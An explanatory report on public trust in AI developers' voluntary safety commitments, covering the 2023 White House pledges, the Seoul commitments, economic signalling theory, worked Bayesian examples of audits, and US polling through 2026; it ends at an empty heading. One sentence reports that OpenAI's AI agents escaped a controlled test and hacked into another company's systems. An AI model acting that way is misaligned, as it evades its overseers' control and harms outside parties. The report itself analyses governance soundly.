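# Public trust and the credibility of AI companies' voluntary safety commitments

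## What voluntary AI safety commitments are and what it means to trust them

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise to take artificial intelligence (AI) safety measures that no law requires. Since 2023 the leading AI developers have made many of these promises, some at events that governments convened and some on their own. They have promised to test their systems for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft, publish what they learn and, in extreme cases, hold back a system whose risks they cannot control. These promises are a form of self-regulation, in which companies write and apply their own rules, individually or as an industry.

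Whether a company will keep a safety commitment is a separate question from whether the public believes it will. People may doubt a promise that the company goes on to keep, or rely on one that it later breaks.

### One promise in detail

In July 2023, seven AI companies signed a list of eight promises at the White House. The first was to do "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system, or try to coax harmful output from it, so that the company finds the weaknesses before anyone else does. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the list, commits the companies to doing this both internally and with outside experts for all major public releases within the list's scope. The companies agreed that testers should look for help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, help with hacking, control of physical equipment, a model's capacity to copy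 itself, and social harms such as discrimination.

The testing promise was fairly specific for a corporate commitment, but it had large gaps. It covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, so it did not require a company to test a new model that only matched those. The companies did not say how many outside experts they would bring in, how long the experts would have, or what finding would stop a release. No one had the job of checking compliance or the power to impose a penalty. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight promises, because the promises' wording gave no test for whether a company had done enough.

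### Why governments and companies have used them

The most obvious reason for using voluntary commitments is that a company can start on them the day it signs, while a legislature needs time to pass a statute. Both the Biden administration and the companies said in 2023 that they expected law to follow. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action. The companies that signed in July had also meant theirs to last until regulations on the same matters came into force.

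The other usual reason for using voluntary commitments is flexibility. Wang and colleagues point out that a voluntary scheme lets companies try different ways of meeting the same goal, pursue aims other than legal compliance, and follow one approach across countries with different legal systems. Flexibility matters more when nobody yet knows the right method. The July 2023 signatories conceded that how to test models was still an open scientific question, and a law passed that summer might have required a poor test for years.

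A single voluntary scheme can also cover companies in several countries. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere agreed to one set of promises, which no single legislature could have imposed on them all. Not everyone who welcomed the agreement thought it sufficient. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield praising the room the agreement left for change, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio adding that regulation would have to accompany it.

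Public trust was one aim of the eight White House promises. Four of them are listed under the heading "Trust", where the administration wrote of a duty to earn it. Three years later, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI) accepted a responsibility to develop the technology in a way that builds trust with customers and the public.

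The main promises so far, by date:

- July 2023: seven companies signed the White House commitments. Eight more signed that September and Apple in July 2024, as Wang and colleagues record.
- December 2023: OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, an example of the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves, as it recalled in OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025).
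- May 2024: sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, which the UK government announced jointly with South Korea.
- July 2025: thirteen independent experts completed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).
- September 2026: six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Crowell & Moring describe as voluntary.

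The European code fits the definition least well because it is an optional way for the companies to meet legal duties that the EU's AI Act places on them whether or not they sign. The Seoul promises overlap with the companies' own frameworks because each signatory agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

### Trust, trustworthiness, credibility and sincerity

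A person who hears that a company will test its models can react in several ways, and everyday English calls most of them "trust". *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper from management research, helps to separate them by defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. A person who trusts a company or institution expects it to do something that matters to her, and she accepts the risk of relying on it whether or not she can monitor or control what it does.

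In the model, trust depends on a person's general propensity to trust and on her judgement of the particular party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Trust may then lead her to take a risk. A parent who lets a child use a chatbot because its maker has promised to test it has moved from trusting to risk-taking, and so has a voter who stops asking for a safety law.

Those three judgements can be wrong, so it helps to reserve the word "trustworthiness" for whether the company would in fact do what people rely on it to do. Polls can measure the public's trust but not a company's trustworthiness, because respondents can report only what they believe.

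Credibility is how likely an informed observer should think it is that a company will keep a given promise, so the same company can make one promise that is credible and another that is not. Perceived sincerity is whether people think the company made the promise to protect the public or to serve itself. A self-interested promise can still be quite credible. For example, the White House signatories promised to guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which they described as core intellectual property. A company has a business reason to keep that promise whether or not it cares about the public. A company can also make a promise sincerely but lack the skill to keep it.

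Baseline trust is how much a public trusts companies or institutions before it hears of a particular promise. It resembles the propensity in the 1995 model but is broader, because it also includes what people already believe about technology companies from using their products or from the news.

### The three grounds applied to an AI company

Mayer and colleagues define ability as competence in a specific domain. Building a capable model and finding out what it might do are different skills, so someone can be impressed by a company's chatbot and still doubt that its staff could tell before release whether the model would help an amateur make a weapon. Accidents can also make people doubt a company's ability. Crowell & Moring write that recent cyber breaches involving AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves) had raised concern about safety by the autumn of 2026.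 The Accord's signatories promised controls to stop their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, but even a well-meaning company could fail to do this.

Benevolence is the extent to which a person believes that the other party wants to do her good. An AI company has investors and customers to satisfy, and most members of the public are at best one of many customers. The companies were open about their mixed motives in the 2023 text, which justified red-teaming as essential for successful products, public confidence and national security. A well-disposed reader can take this as good news, since the company's interest matches her own, while a suspicious reader can take it as an admission that the testing is there to sell the product. People judge a promise's sincerity mostly by whether they think the company means them well, and the wording does little to settle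 that.

Under the 1995 definition, a party has integrity if it holds to a set of principles and the person judging it finds those principles acceptable. The Seoul text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows how a company could meet the first condition without the second. The signatories undertook to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. Keeping to that when a rival is about to release a model would be good evidence that a company holds to its principles. But the companies set the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may change their approach later if they publish their reasons. A company that loosened its thresholds and explained why might well have stayed within the terms, but a citizen who had relied on the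 stricter version could still fairly feel let down. A citizen who had thought the thresholds too lax from the start would have had no reason to trust the company, however faithfully it kept to them.

These doubts call for different remedies. Good test results and a long run without accidents should, in principle, ease doubts about a company's ability. Easing doubts about its integrity takes a history of kept promises, or a penalty large enough to deter it from breaking them. Benevolence is the hardest to demonstrate, because an inspector can establish what a company did far more easily than why. But someone who is sure that a company can and will keep its promise may not care much about its motives.

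### When trust and trustworthiness come apart

Trust and trustworthiness can combine in four ways. People who trust a company that deserves it rely on its promise without being harmed. People who distrust a company that does not deserve trust are not deceived, and they can avoid the product or press for a law, although the danger remains. Trusting a company that does not deserve it and distrusting one that does are both mistakes, and they do different kinds of damage.

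When people trust an untrustworthy company, they lower their guard. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. They write that this can happen when a company claims to take part but does nothing, does only some of what it promised, or acts in ways that outsiders cannot verify. The harm extends beyond the people who use the product. If voters and legislators believe that the companies are already handling AI safety, they have less reason to pass the laws that the 2023 promises were supposed to precede.

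If people distrust a trustworthy company, it pays for careful testing and gets no credit, while a careless competitor saves the money and looks no worse. Over time this weakens the reward for being careful. Distrust may also lead the public to ignore sound safety information, or to demand rules against things the company does not do. Sometimes the company causes this distrust by disclosing too little, but it can have good reasons for not disclosing more. Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what they had disclosed (the average was 53%), and they accept that some may have kept promises without publishing evidence, for instance because security details would help an attacker. They also think that most companies could reveal more without disadvantage to themselves.

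Raising trust is therefore a good aim only if people can also tell careful AI companies from careless ones. An advertising campaign that raised trust in every AI company equally would help the careful ones get the trust they deserve, but it would also expose people to the careless ones.

### Promises to a public that already doubts

The difficulty is practical because baseline trust is low. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys on AI, concluded that people broadly support regulation but trust neither technology companies nor governments to do it well on their own. In British polling from 2023 that the review cites, 18% of adults were confident that technology companies would develop AI responsibly, and 68% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it effectively.

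A public that already distrusts a company may simply discount its promises. A promise may even increase that distrust if people take it for public relations or an attempt to head off a law. But it could also be useful to people who do not believe it, because it gives them a standard to hold the company to. Ben Garfinkel, the director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted something similar in the UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments, saying they would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

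If a promise alone is not enough for such a public, the main candidates for strengthening it are verification and enforcement. Verification is any means by which outsiders can check that a company is keeping its promise, such as a third-party audit, in which an outside body examines the company's practices or claims. Enforcement is a penalty or other consequence that someone outside the company can impose if it breaks the promise. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be exposed to another party whether or not one can monitor that party. Under this definition, verification and enforcement can work by reducing how much trust people need, without having to make them trust the company.

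But checks and penalties shift some of the need for trust to the people who carry them out, and a public that doubts both the companies and the government may doubt these people too. For example, the signatories of the 2026 Accord agreed in December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A person who distrusts the companies will want to know who chooses the auditor, who pays it, and whether it may publish unfavorable findings.

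## Theory of when a promise should be believed

An outsider can learn something about a company from its promise only if a company that did not mean it would have been less likely to make it. Economists have worked out the implications of this for statements that require no sacrifice and for actions that do. Their models are much simpler than any real company, but they help explain why two reasonable people can disagree about the same safety pledge.

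### Cheap talk

*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) describes cheap talk as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. A voluntary safety commitment is not legally binding, and it can also be costless and nonverifiable. Signing a pledge to test a model costs a company the same whether or not it intends to run the tests, and outsiders often cannot see whether it ran them. Keeping the pledge may be expensive, but a company that doesn't plan to keep it can ignore that expense.

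Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that cheap talk is sometimes credible but does not generally lead to good outcomes. In Crawford and Sobel's (1982) model in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies, and the receiver can learn more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

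Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and only the company knows the number. A legislator wants to regulate according to the true figure, while the company wants her to act as if the model were 0.1 safer than it is. If she believed the exact figures the company reported, it would add 0.1 to each one, so she can't take them at face value.

Two vaguer messages can still be believed. Suppose the company says "poor" for anything below 0.3 and "good" for anything above it. The legislator will then act on the average of the range she hears, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A company with a model at exactly 0.3 would like her to act on 0.4, which is midway between the two averages, so it gains nothing by switching messages. With a safer model it prefers to say "good", and with a less safe one it prefers to admit "poor". But if the company wants to exaggerate by 0.25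 or more, no such cutoff exists, and the legislator learns nothing from its messages.

On this account, when the public has only a company's word to go on, the most believable promises are those the company would want to keep anyway, such as protecting its model weights from theft. A promise to hold back a profitable model is much harder to believe, because this is where the company's interests and the public's differ most.

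Talk can also help companies coordinate. Farrell studied firms that were each thinking of entering a market with room for only one, and found that cheap talk helped them partly sort out who would enter. It could not coordinate them completely if their interests conflicted even slightly. AI companies that all want a common testing method might therefore agree on one by talking, but talk is less likely to settle which of them should delay a release.

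### Costly signals

A company's spending may reveal more than its words. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer could pick out productive workers before hiring them. In his example, education doesn't make anyone more productive. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching level *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2.

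An applicant who reaches the required level of education earns 1 more than one who does not. Less productive applicants will not meet a requirement above 1, because doing so would cost them more than they gain. More productive applicants will meet any requirement below 2. If the requirement is between 1 and 2, the employer can therefore tell the two groups apart by their education alone.

This works only because education is less of a burden for the more productive group. If the burden were the same for both groups, either both would get an education or neither would. So being expensive does not make something a good signal. An AI company that spends $50 million on advertising its safety work shows that it has the money, but a careless competitor of the same size could buy the same advertisements. Opening its test records to outsiders is a better signal, because a company that ran the tests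 it promised has fairly little to fear from this, while one that skipped them could lose a lot.

Spence also notes that a characteristic can signal one kind of ability and not another. An expensive testing laboratory may be good evidence that a company can test its models, but poor evidence that it would act on a bad result. Signals can also be wasteful. In his example, raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 costs the productive applicants more, but the employer learns nothing new.

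Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the idea of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They define these signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. They describe four types, which political scientists have used to study how states convince each other of their intentions. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguishes the types by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what happens later.

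A company **ties its hands** when it makes a promise before an audience that will punish it for backing down. It faces no penalty if it keeps its word. The brief's examples include public commitments to test and evaluate AI models, roughly what the White House signatories promised in 2023. The same pledge can therefore be cheap talk or a costly signal, depending on whether anyone would notice and punish a breach.

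**Sunk costs** are costs the company has already paid and can't recover, such as a large investment in testing facilities. A company that never meant to test would get little use from the facilities, so the investment is some evidence of sincerity. But the company can still ignore what the tests find.

**Installment costs** are fixed costs that the company will pay in the future. The brief's examples include sustained verification of AI systems and tools that track the use of AI chips in data centers. It also counts Anthropic's early decision to delay its chatbot Claude as an installment cost, because the company gave up revenue. Quek points out that a sender may later stop paying, so it may also need to tie its hands. For example, a company that announces yearly audits could cancel them after a bad year, unless its contract with the auditor makes that expensive.

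**Reducible costs** are costs that the company pays at the start but can offset later, depending on what it does. The brief's example is investment in more interpretable models, whose workings are easier to inspect. A purer case would be a refundable deposit of, say, $100 million, which a trustee would return only if inspectors found that the company had kept its promise.

Quek tested the four types in experiments and found that each could improve credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. If this carried over to companies, a small refundable deposit might improve a company's credibility more than a small donation to safety research. But his theory is about states, and it isn't obvious that people judge companies the same way. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends costly signals when trust is low, but warns that commercial actors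 may think about the costs differently from governments.

Signals can also lose their value over time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) discusses how hard a signal is to send without taking the action it is supposed to indicate, and how perverse incentives might change its meaning. A safety badge may be informative at first, when only careful companies get it. Once customers start rewarding the badge, careless companies have a reason to look for the easiest way to get it.

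### Claims that outsiders can check

A company can also move beyond cheap talk by making its claims checkable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with "verifiable disclosure", in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Withholding information can then be revealing. If companies can publish test results that nobody can fake, the company with the best results will publish them. The next best will then publish too, so that people don't group it with the worse companies, and this continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing.

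The argument fails if companies have innocent reasons to stay silent, as AI companies sometimes do about security details. An outsider then can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or protecting a legitimate secret.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report with a lead author then at OpenAI, urged AI developers to go beyond ethical principles and make verifiable claims. It defines these as falsifiable statements whose likely truth people can assess using evidence and arguments. The claims it says developers might make vary a lot in how easily they can be checked. An outsider with the right access could check whether a company had followed its stated data usage protocols. It is much less clear what would show that a company had failed to act "in a way that aligns with society's interests".

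Brundage and colleagues compare AI with air travel. People who board a plane rely on the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround flying, not on a manufacturer's publicity about safety. For AI, they propose institutional, software and hardware mechanisms that could play a similar role. These include third-party audits, records of how developers built and deployed a system, and precise measurement of the computing power a project used.

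A method from safety engineering separates a claim from the evidence for it and from the argument that links the two. A company might claim that, before releasing a model, it tested whether the model could help with biological weapons. The evidence could be dated test records and the testers' reports. The argument would have to explain why those tests would probably have found a dangerous ability if the model had one. The argument is easy to leave out, and a company can have complete records of a test that was too weak to find anything.

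Third-party auditors can help when a company has innocent reasons for silence, because they can examine private information under secure conditions and report whether the company's claims are accurate. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors need enough information and strong reputational and professional incentives to be truthful. They also accept that outsiders cannot verify every important claim, and that verification alone would not ensure responsible development. They want people to trust a claim in proportion to the evidence, rather than accept or reject it blindly.

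### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a formula for calculating how much a piece of evidence should change someone's beliefs. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured how often insincere AI companies make pledges or pass audits.

Take two observers who are unsure whether a company is sincere, meaning that it intends to keep its promise. The trusting observer starts out 60% confident that it is, and the distrusting observer 20%. Both think that a sincere company would always make the pledge and that an insincere one would make it 90% of the time. If *s* is an observer's starting probability, the probability after hearing the pledge is:

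*s* × 1 / (*s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 0.9)

The distrusting observer can picture 100 companies, of which 20 are sincere. All 20 make the pledge, and so do 72 of the other 80. Of the 92 that pledge, 20 are sincere, so the pledge raises the observer's estimate from 20% to about 22%. By the same calculation, the trusting observer's estimate rises from 60% to 62.5%. Neither learns much from the pledge, because most insincere companies make it too.

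Suppose the pledge is replaced with an audit that sincere companies pass 90% of the time and insincere ones 20% of the time. Of the distrusting observer's 100 companies, 18 sincere ones and 16 insincere ones pass, so a pass raises her estimate that a company is sincere to about 53%. The trusting observer's estimate rises to about 87%.

But this assumes that both observers trust the auditor. Suppose instead that the distrusting observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the auditor is lax and passes 90% of companies, sincere or not. She then expects an insincere company to pass 55% of the time, the average of 20% and 90%. A pass raises her belief that the company is sincere to only about 29%.

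| Evidence | Observer who starts at 60% | Observer who starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The company makes the pledge | 62.5% | 22% |
| The company passes an audit, and the observer trusts the auditor | 87% | 53% |
| The company passes an audit, and the observer thinks the auditor is 50% likely to be lax | 71% | 29% |

Passing the trusted audit raises the distrusting observer's confidence only to about 53%, still below the 60% at which the other observer started. If she thought there was a 10% chance that the auditor was lax, a pass would raise it only to about 45%. For a pass to make her 90% confident, the audit would have to be so strict that only 2.5% of insincere companies passed.

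The distrusting observer should also revise her opinion of the auditor. She thought most companies were insincere, so she expected a strict auditor to fail most of them. When the company passes, her probability that the auditor is lax rises from 50% to about 73%. If the company had failed, that probability would have dropped to about 13%. This suggests a new auditor could struggle to win over a suspicious public by publishing passes, and might need to publish some failures first.

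The example treats companies as either sincere or insincere, although a sincere company may lack the skill to keep its promise and an insincere one may keep it out of fear. It treats the pass rates as fixed, but companies can learn to pass an audit without becoming safer, or become safer because they expect one. It also assumes that the two observers agree on how companies behave and differ only in how much they trust the company at the start.

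They may well disagree about how companies behave, too. Someone might think that careful companies hesitate to promise what they may be unable to deliver, so that only 80% of sincere companies would pledge, compared with 90% of insincere ones. A pledge should then make her trust the company less, lowering her estimate of the chance that it is sincere from 20% to about 18%. This example shows how people with these beliefs should respond, but their actual responses may differ because real people may not follow Bayes' rule.

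### When keeping a promise pays

Sincerity matters less if a company would lose by breaking its promise. A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if:

(chance of detection × penalty) + lost reputation > gain from breaking it

Lost reputation here means the company's expected loss, allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. A voluntary promise has no penalty attached, so its credibility depends entirely on reputation. Reputation can be a weak restraint when trust is already low, because a company that people expect to break its word has less to lose by doing so. But AI companies repeatedly make promises to the same governments and customers, so they have more reason to protect a reputation than Spence's job applicants, who look for work too rarely to build one.

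Suppose a company has promised to finish a set of tests before each release, and it would gain $100 million by skipping them. If it skips them, it has a 20% chance of being caught and paying a $500 million penalty, and it also expects to lose $50 million through damage to its reputation. Its total expected loss is $150 million, so it runs the tests. Then a competitor prepares to release a similar model, and the gain from skipping the tests and releasing first rises to $200 million. Skipping the tests is now more profitable than running them, even though the company's character and the penalty haven't changed. If an auditor raised the chance of detection to 40%, the expected loss would rise to at least $250 million, and keeping the promise would again be more profitable.

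Competition raises the gain from breaking a promise because a delay can permanently lose a company some of its customers, rather than just postpone its sales. Investors and staff may leave for competitors too. A company that thinks its competitors are secretly skipping their tests may also see its own restraint as giving them an advantage without making the world much safer. Brundage and colleagues (2020) warn that a lack of verifiable claims could encourage a "race to the bottom", in which developers give up safety for a competitive edge. They describe a similar problem in arms control, where states that can't verify each other's conduct may cheat because they assume the others are cheating.

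A company that would happily wait if its competitors did has its own reason to want verification, because it would benefit from proof that they are waiting. Competition can also encourage companies to keep their promises, if customers prefer careful companies and can tell which ones they are. A company that breaks a promise then has more to lose, because its customers can go elsewhere.

A company can try to change the calculation in advance with a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes it for breaking its word or prevents it from doing so. The 2020 report suggests that AI developers could adopt different legal structures, or make a legal commitment that changes whose interests their directors must serve. One proposal it cites, the Windfall Clause, would have companies commit in advance to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits. The harder these devices are to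 undo, the more strongly they bind the company. The Seoul commitments let a company rewrite its own safety thresholds whenever it publishes a reason, so those thresholds bind it only weakly.

Outsiders can also raise the cost of carelessness without a new law. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, suggest that insurers could do this by charging riskier companies more, which would make it less attractive to understate risks. They compare this with commercial property, where owners facing higher premiums made improvements such as new roofs to get better rates. One advantage is that a company pays the higher premium before any accident, whereas a fine comes afterwards and may be more than a ruined company can pay. But Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the opacity of AI systems makes it difficult for insurers to estimate the risk, and they do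 not claim that markets alone can protect the public.

### Whether audits can do harm

Two British scholars gave reasons to doubt that more checking is better, even when people trust whoever does it. Michael Power, who studies accounting, described in *The Audit Society* (1997) how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Auditors often couldn't judge the quality of the work, so they examined the organization's own systems for controlling it. Organizations responded by making themselves easy to audit. Some kept the paperwork apart from the real work, so the audit changed little. In others, staff reshaped their work around what the auditors looked at. Either way, the public could be reassured without learning much about the work.

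In *A Question of Trust* (2002), her Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that targets and constant checking can damage the trust they were meant to restore, because they push professionals to satisfy regulators when they should be serving patients or pupils. She also doubted that greater openness makes people more trusting. She pointed out that checks can't replace trust altogether, since people must still trust whoever does the checking.

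Power's objection can be put in terms of the worked example, where an audit is informative because insincere companies fail it more often than sincere ones. If the audit mostly checks whether a company has the right documents, an insincere company can hire people to write them, and its pass rate will approach that of a sincere company. When the two rates are equal, a pass is no evidence of sincerity, but it could still do harm if the public believed the audit was strict. A large, careless company might even do better than a small, careful one because it has more staff to deal with the auditors.

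The usual reply is that this depends on how the audit is designed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the danger of audits becoming a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent challenges, and several of its proposals would help to prevent this. Auditors would get secure access to non-public information, including the inner workings of models and interviews with staff. They could choose their own criteria instead of only confirming results on tests that the company had selected. They would examine how the whole company makes safety decisions, and their findings would lapse when important assumptions behind them stopped being true. To protect auditors' independence, the paper calls for them to disclose financial ties and for rules against companies shopping around for a favorable auditor. These proposals address the specific failures that Power described,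 although several of the paper's authors work for organizations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so may have an interest in the demand for audits.

O'Neill favoured what she called "intelligent accountability", in which people with enough time and experience judge the evidence and report on it, relying less on standard indicators. The kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would be fairly close to this. Her worry about displacing trust also seems less serious for AI companies than for doctors or teachers, because the public trusts AI companies much less to begin with. The worry may apply better inside the companies. Even with a well-designed audit, engineers who would have looked for unexpected dangers on their own initiative might come to treat the auditor's list as their whole job.

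Good design also has practical limits for now. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for AI audits. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they write that the top two levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. They describe the lowest level, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, as the peak of current practice. An observer who doubts the company therefore has some reason to doubt the audit's result too.

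## What Americans tell pollsters about AI companies and their promises

Pollsters have often asked Americans whether they trust AI companies, but rarely whether they expect a company to keep a particular promise. The polls from 2025 and 2026 therefore mostly measure general trust. A few also touch on whether people think the companies are sincere, and several cover what people would like instead of company promises.

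### Trust in the companies and their leaders

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Asked how much trust they had, 45% said none at all, 29% not so much, 21% some and 3% a lot. The pollsters questioned 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to 최's report for the South Korean news agency Newspim, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*.

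The 74% could partly be a reaction to news from around the time of the poll. Over the summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and in September a researcher left Anthropic saying that AI might wipe out humanity.

Trust in AI companies was already low in late 2025, when only 15% of Americans in a survey published by Anthropic said they trusted these companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The sample was very large for an opinion poll. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent…* reports that the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025.

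Gallup and Bentley University have asked a similar question every year since 2023. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the 2023 and 2024 figures. Trust fell more sharply among adults under 30, from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

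In the most recent poll, from November 2026, 33% of adults had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for any other group they were asked about (Pew Research Center, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*, 2026).

| Poll | When | Whom or what people were judging | Share expressing trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nov–Dec 2025 | AI companies, to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% |
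| Gallup | 2026 | Businesses, to use AI responsibly | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Sept 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | Nov 2026 | Technology leaders, to act in the public's best interests | 33% |

The pollsters asked about different things, so the table doesn't show that trust rose from 15% to 33% over a year. Anthropic's question is probably the most demanding, because a person can think a company is honest and still not want it to decide how everyone else will live with AI. Gallup's "businesses" include any bank or employer that uses an AI tool, so its figure is a weaker measure of trust in the companies that build the models. Still, no more than a third of Americans expressed trust in response to any version of the question.

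In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 2026, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. This worry isn't quite distrust, since someone might believe that a company runs every test it has promised and still think it promised too few. The poll also found that many Americans lacked confidence in the companies' ability to regulate themselves, which bears more directly on voluntary commitments, and that most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

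### What people think the companies are after

The best American evidence on whether people think AI companies are sincere comes from a June 2026 Verasight poll that asked 1,690 adults about the regulations AI companies had proposed for their own industry. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% said the proposals were primarily designed to benefit the companies, 9% said primarily to protect the public, and 15% said both equally. The remaining 33% weren't sure or didn't have enough information. Among those with a view, about 64% chose the companies' benefit and about 14% chose the public's protection.

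The wording of the answers may have widened the gap. The option about benefiting the companies included a reason for suspicion, that they were shaping the rules to favor established firms. The option about protecting the public said the companies were "genuinely trying to prevent harm". A respondent who thought the companies meant fairly well, but wouldn't go as far as "genuinely", had to pick the mixed answer or say she was unsure. The 9% is therefore better read as the share who think well of the companies without much reservation.

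The question also concerned proposed laws rather than voluntary commitments. A company that helps write a law may be trying to burden its smaller competitors, which a pledge to test its own models would not do. But the law would also bind the company afterwards. Verasight did not ask which of the two the public would regard with more suspicion, and it is hard to say.

The Verasight result suggests that an AI company cannot count on goodwill when it announces a safety measure, because few people assume the measure is meant to benefit them. People who doubt a company's motives may still expect it to keep its word.

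Another Verasight result is easy to misuse. Asked whether they trusted the U.S. government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. "The situation" was one dispute over one model, so the 56% mostly tells us how many people had not followed that story. Verasight's more general question is a better guide. When the government and AI companies disagree over safety, 49% said the government should generally have the final say and 16% the companies, while 35% were unsure. (The firm's data page gives the dates of the survey as June 18–19. Verasight (2026), in a fuller report on the same respondents, gives June 18–29.)

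### What people would prefer to a company's word

Most Americans want someone outside the AI companies to be involved. They are less clear about who, and their answers depend a good deal on how the pollster sets up the choice.

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in which people could choose more than one answer. In it, 54% said the government should create rules for private companies developing AI, and 53% said companies should work together on a shared set of rules. At least 7% must have chosen both, and the true overlap could be much larger. Only 16% would let each company write its own rules. The public is therefore open to companies setting rules together but rejects letting each company answer only to itself, which is roughly how the companies' own safety frameworks began.

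People were more decided about testing. In the same survey, 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests before release, while 48% wanted the government to run them and 37% wanted each company to run its own. This matters for third-party audits because it suggests that many people who don't want companies to check themselves wouldn't be satisfied with a government inspector either.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which does research and polling on advanced AI, reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. Asked to choose, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models over voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards over company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Of the results here, the 65–22 split is the closest to a direct measure of opinion on voluntary commitments. The gap on review was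 smaller among voters aged 18 to 34, half of whom preferred required review.

Alongside Gallup's figures, the AIPI result looks more like a preference for government-led rules than hostility to company rules. Many Americans are happy for companies to agree on rules among themselves, but would rather the government led if there could be only one set.

Other pollsters found large majorities for outside requirements of various kinds:

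- Quinnipiac found 86% in favor of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% against.
- In Verasight's survey 89% supported compulsory publication of safety-test results, and the same share supported third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Some 80% would let the federal government block a risky system.
- MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

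When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, the top answers were holding AI companies legally liable for harm (47%) and prioritizing safety over growth (44%). Liability would apply whether or not a company had made voluntary safety commitments.

### Whether a pause would make people trust the companies more

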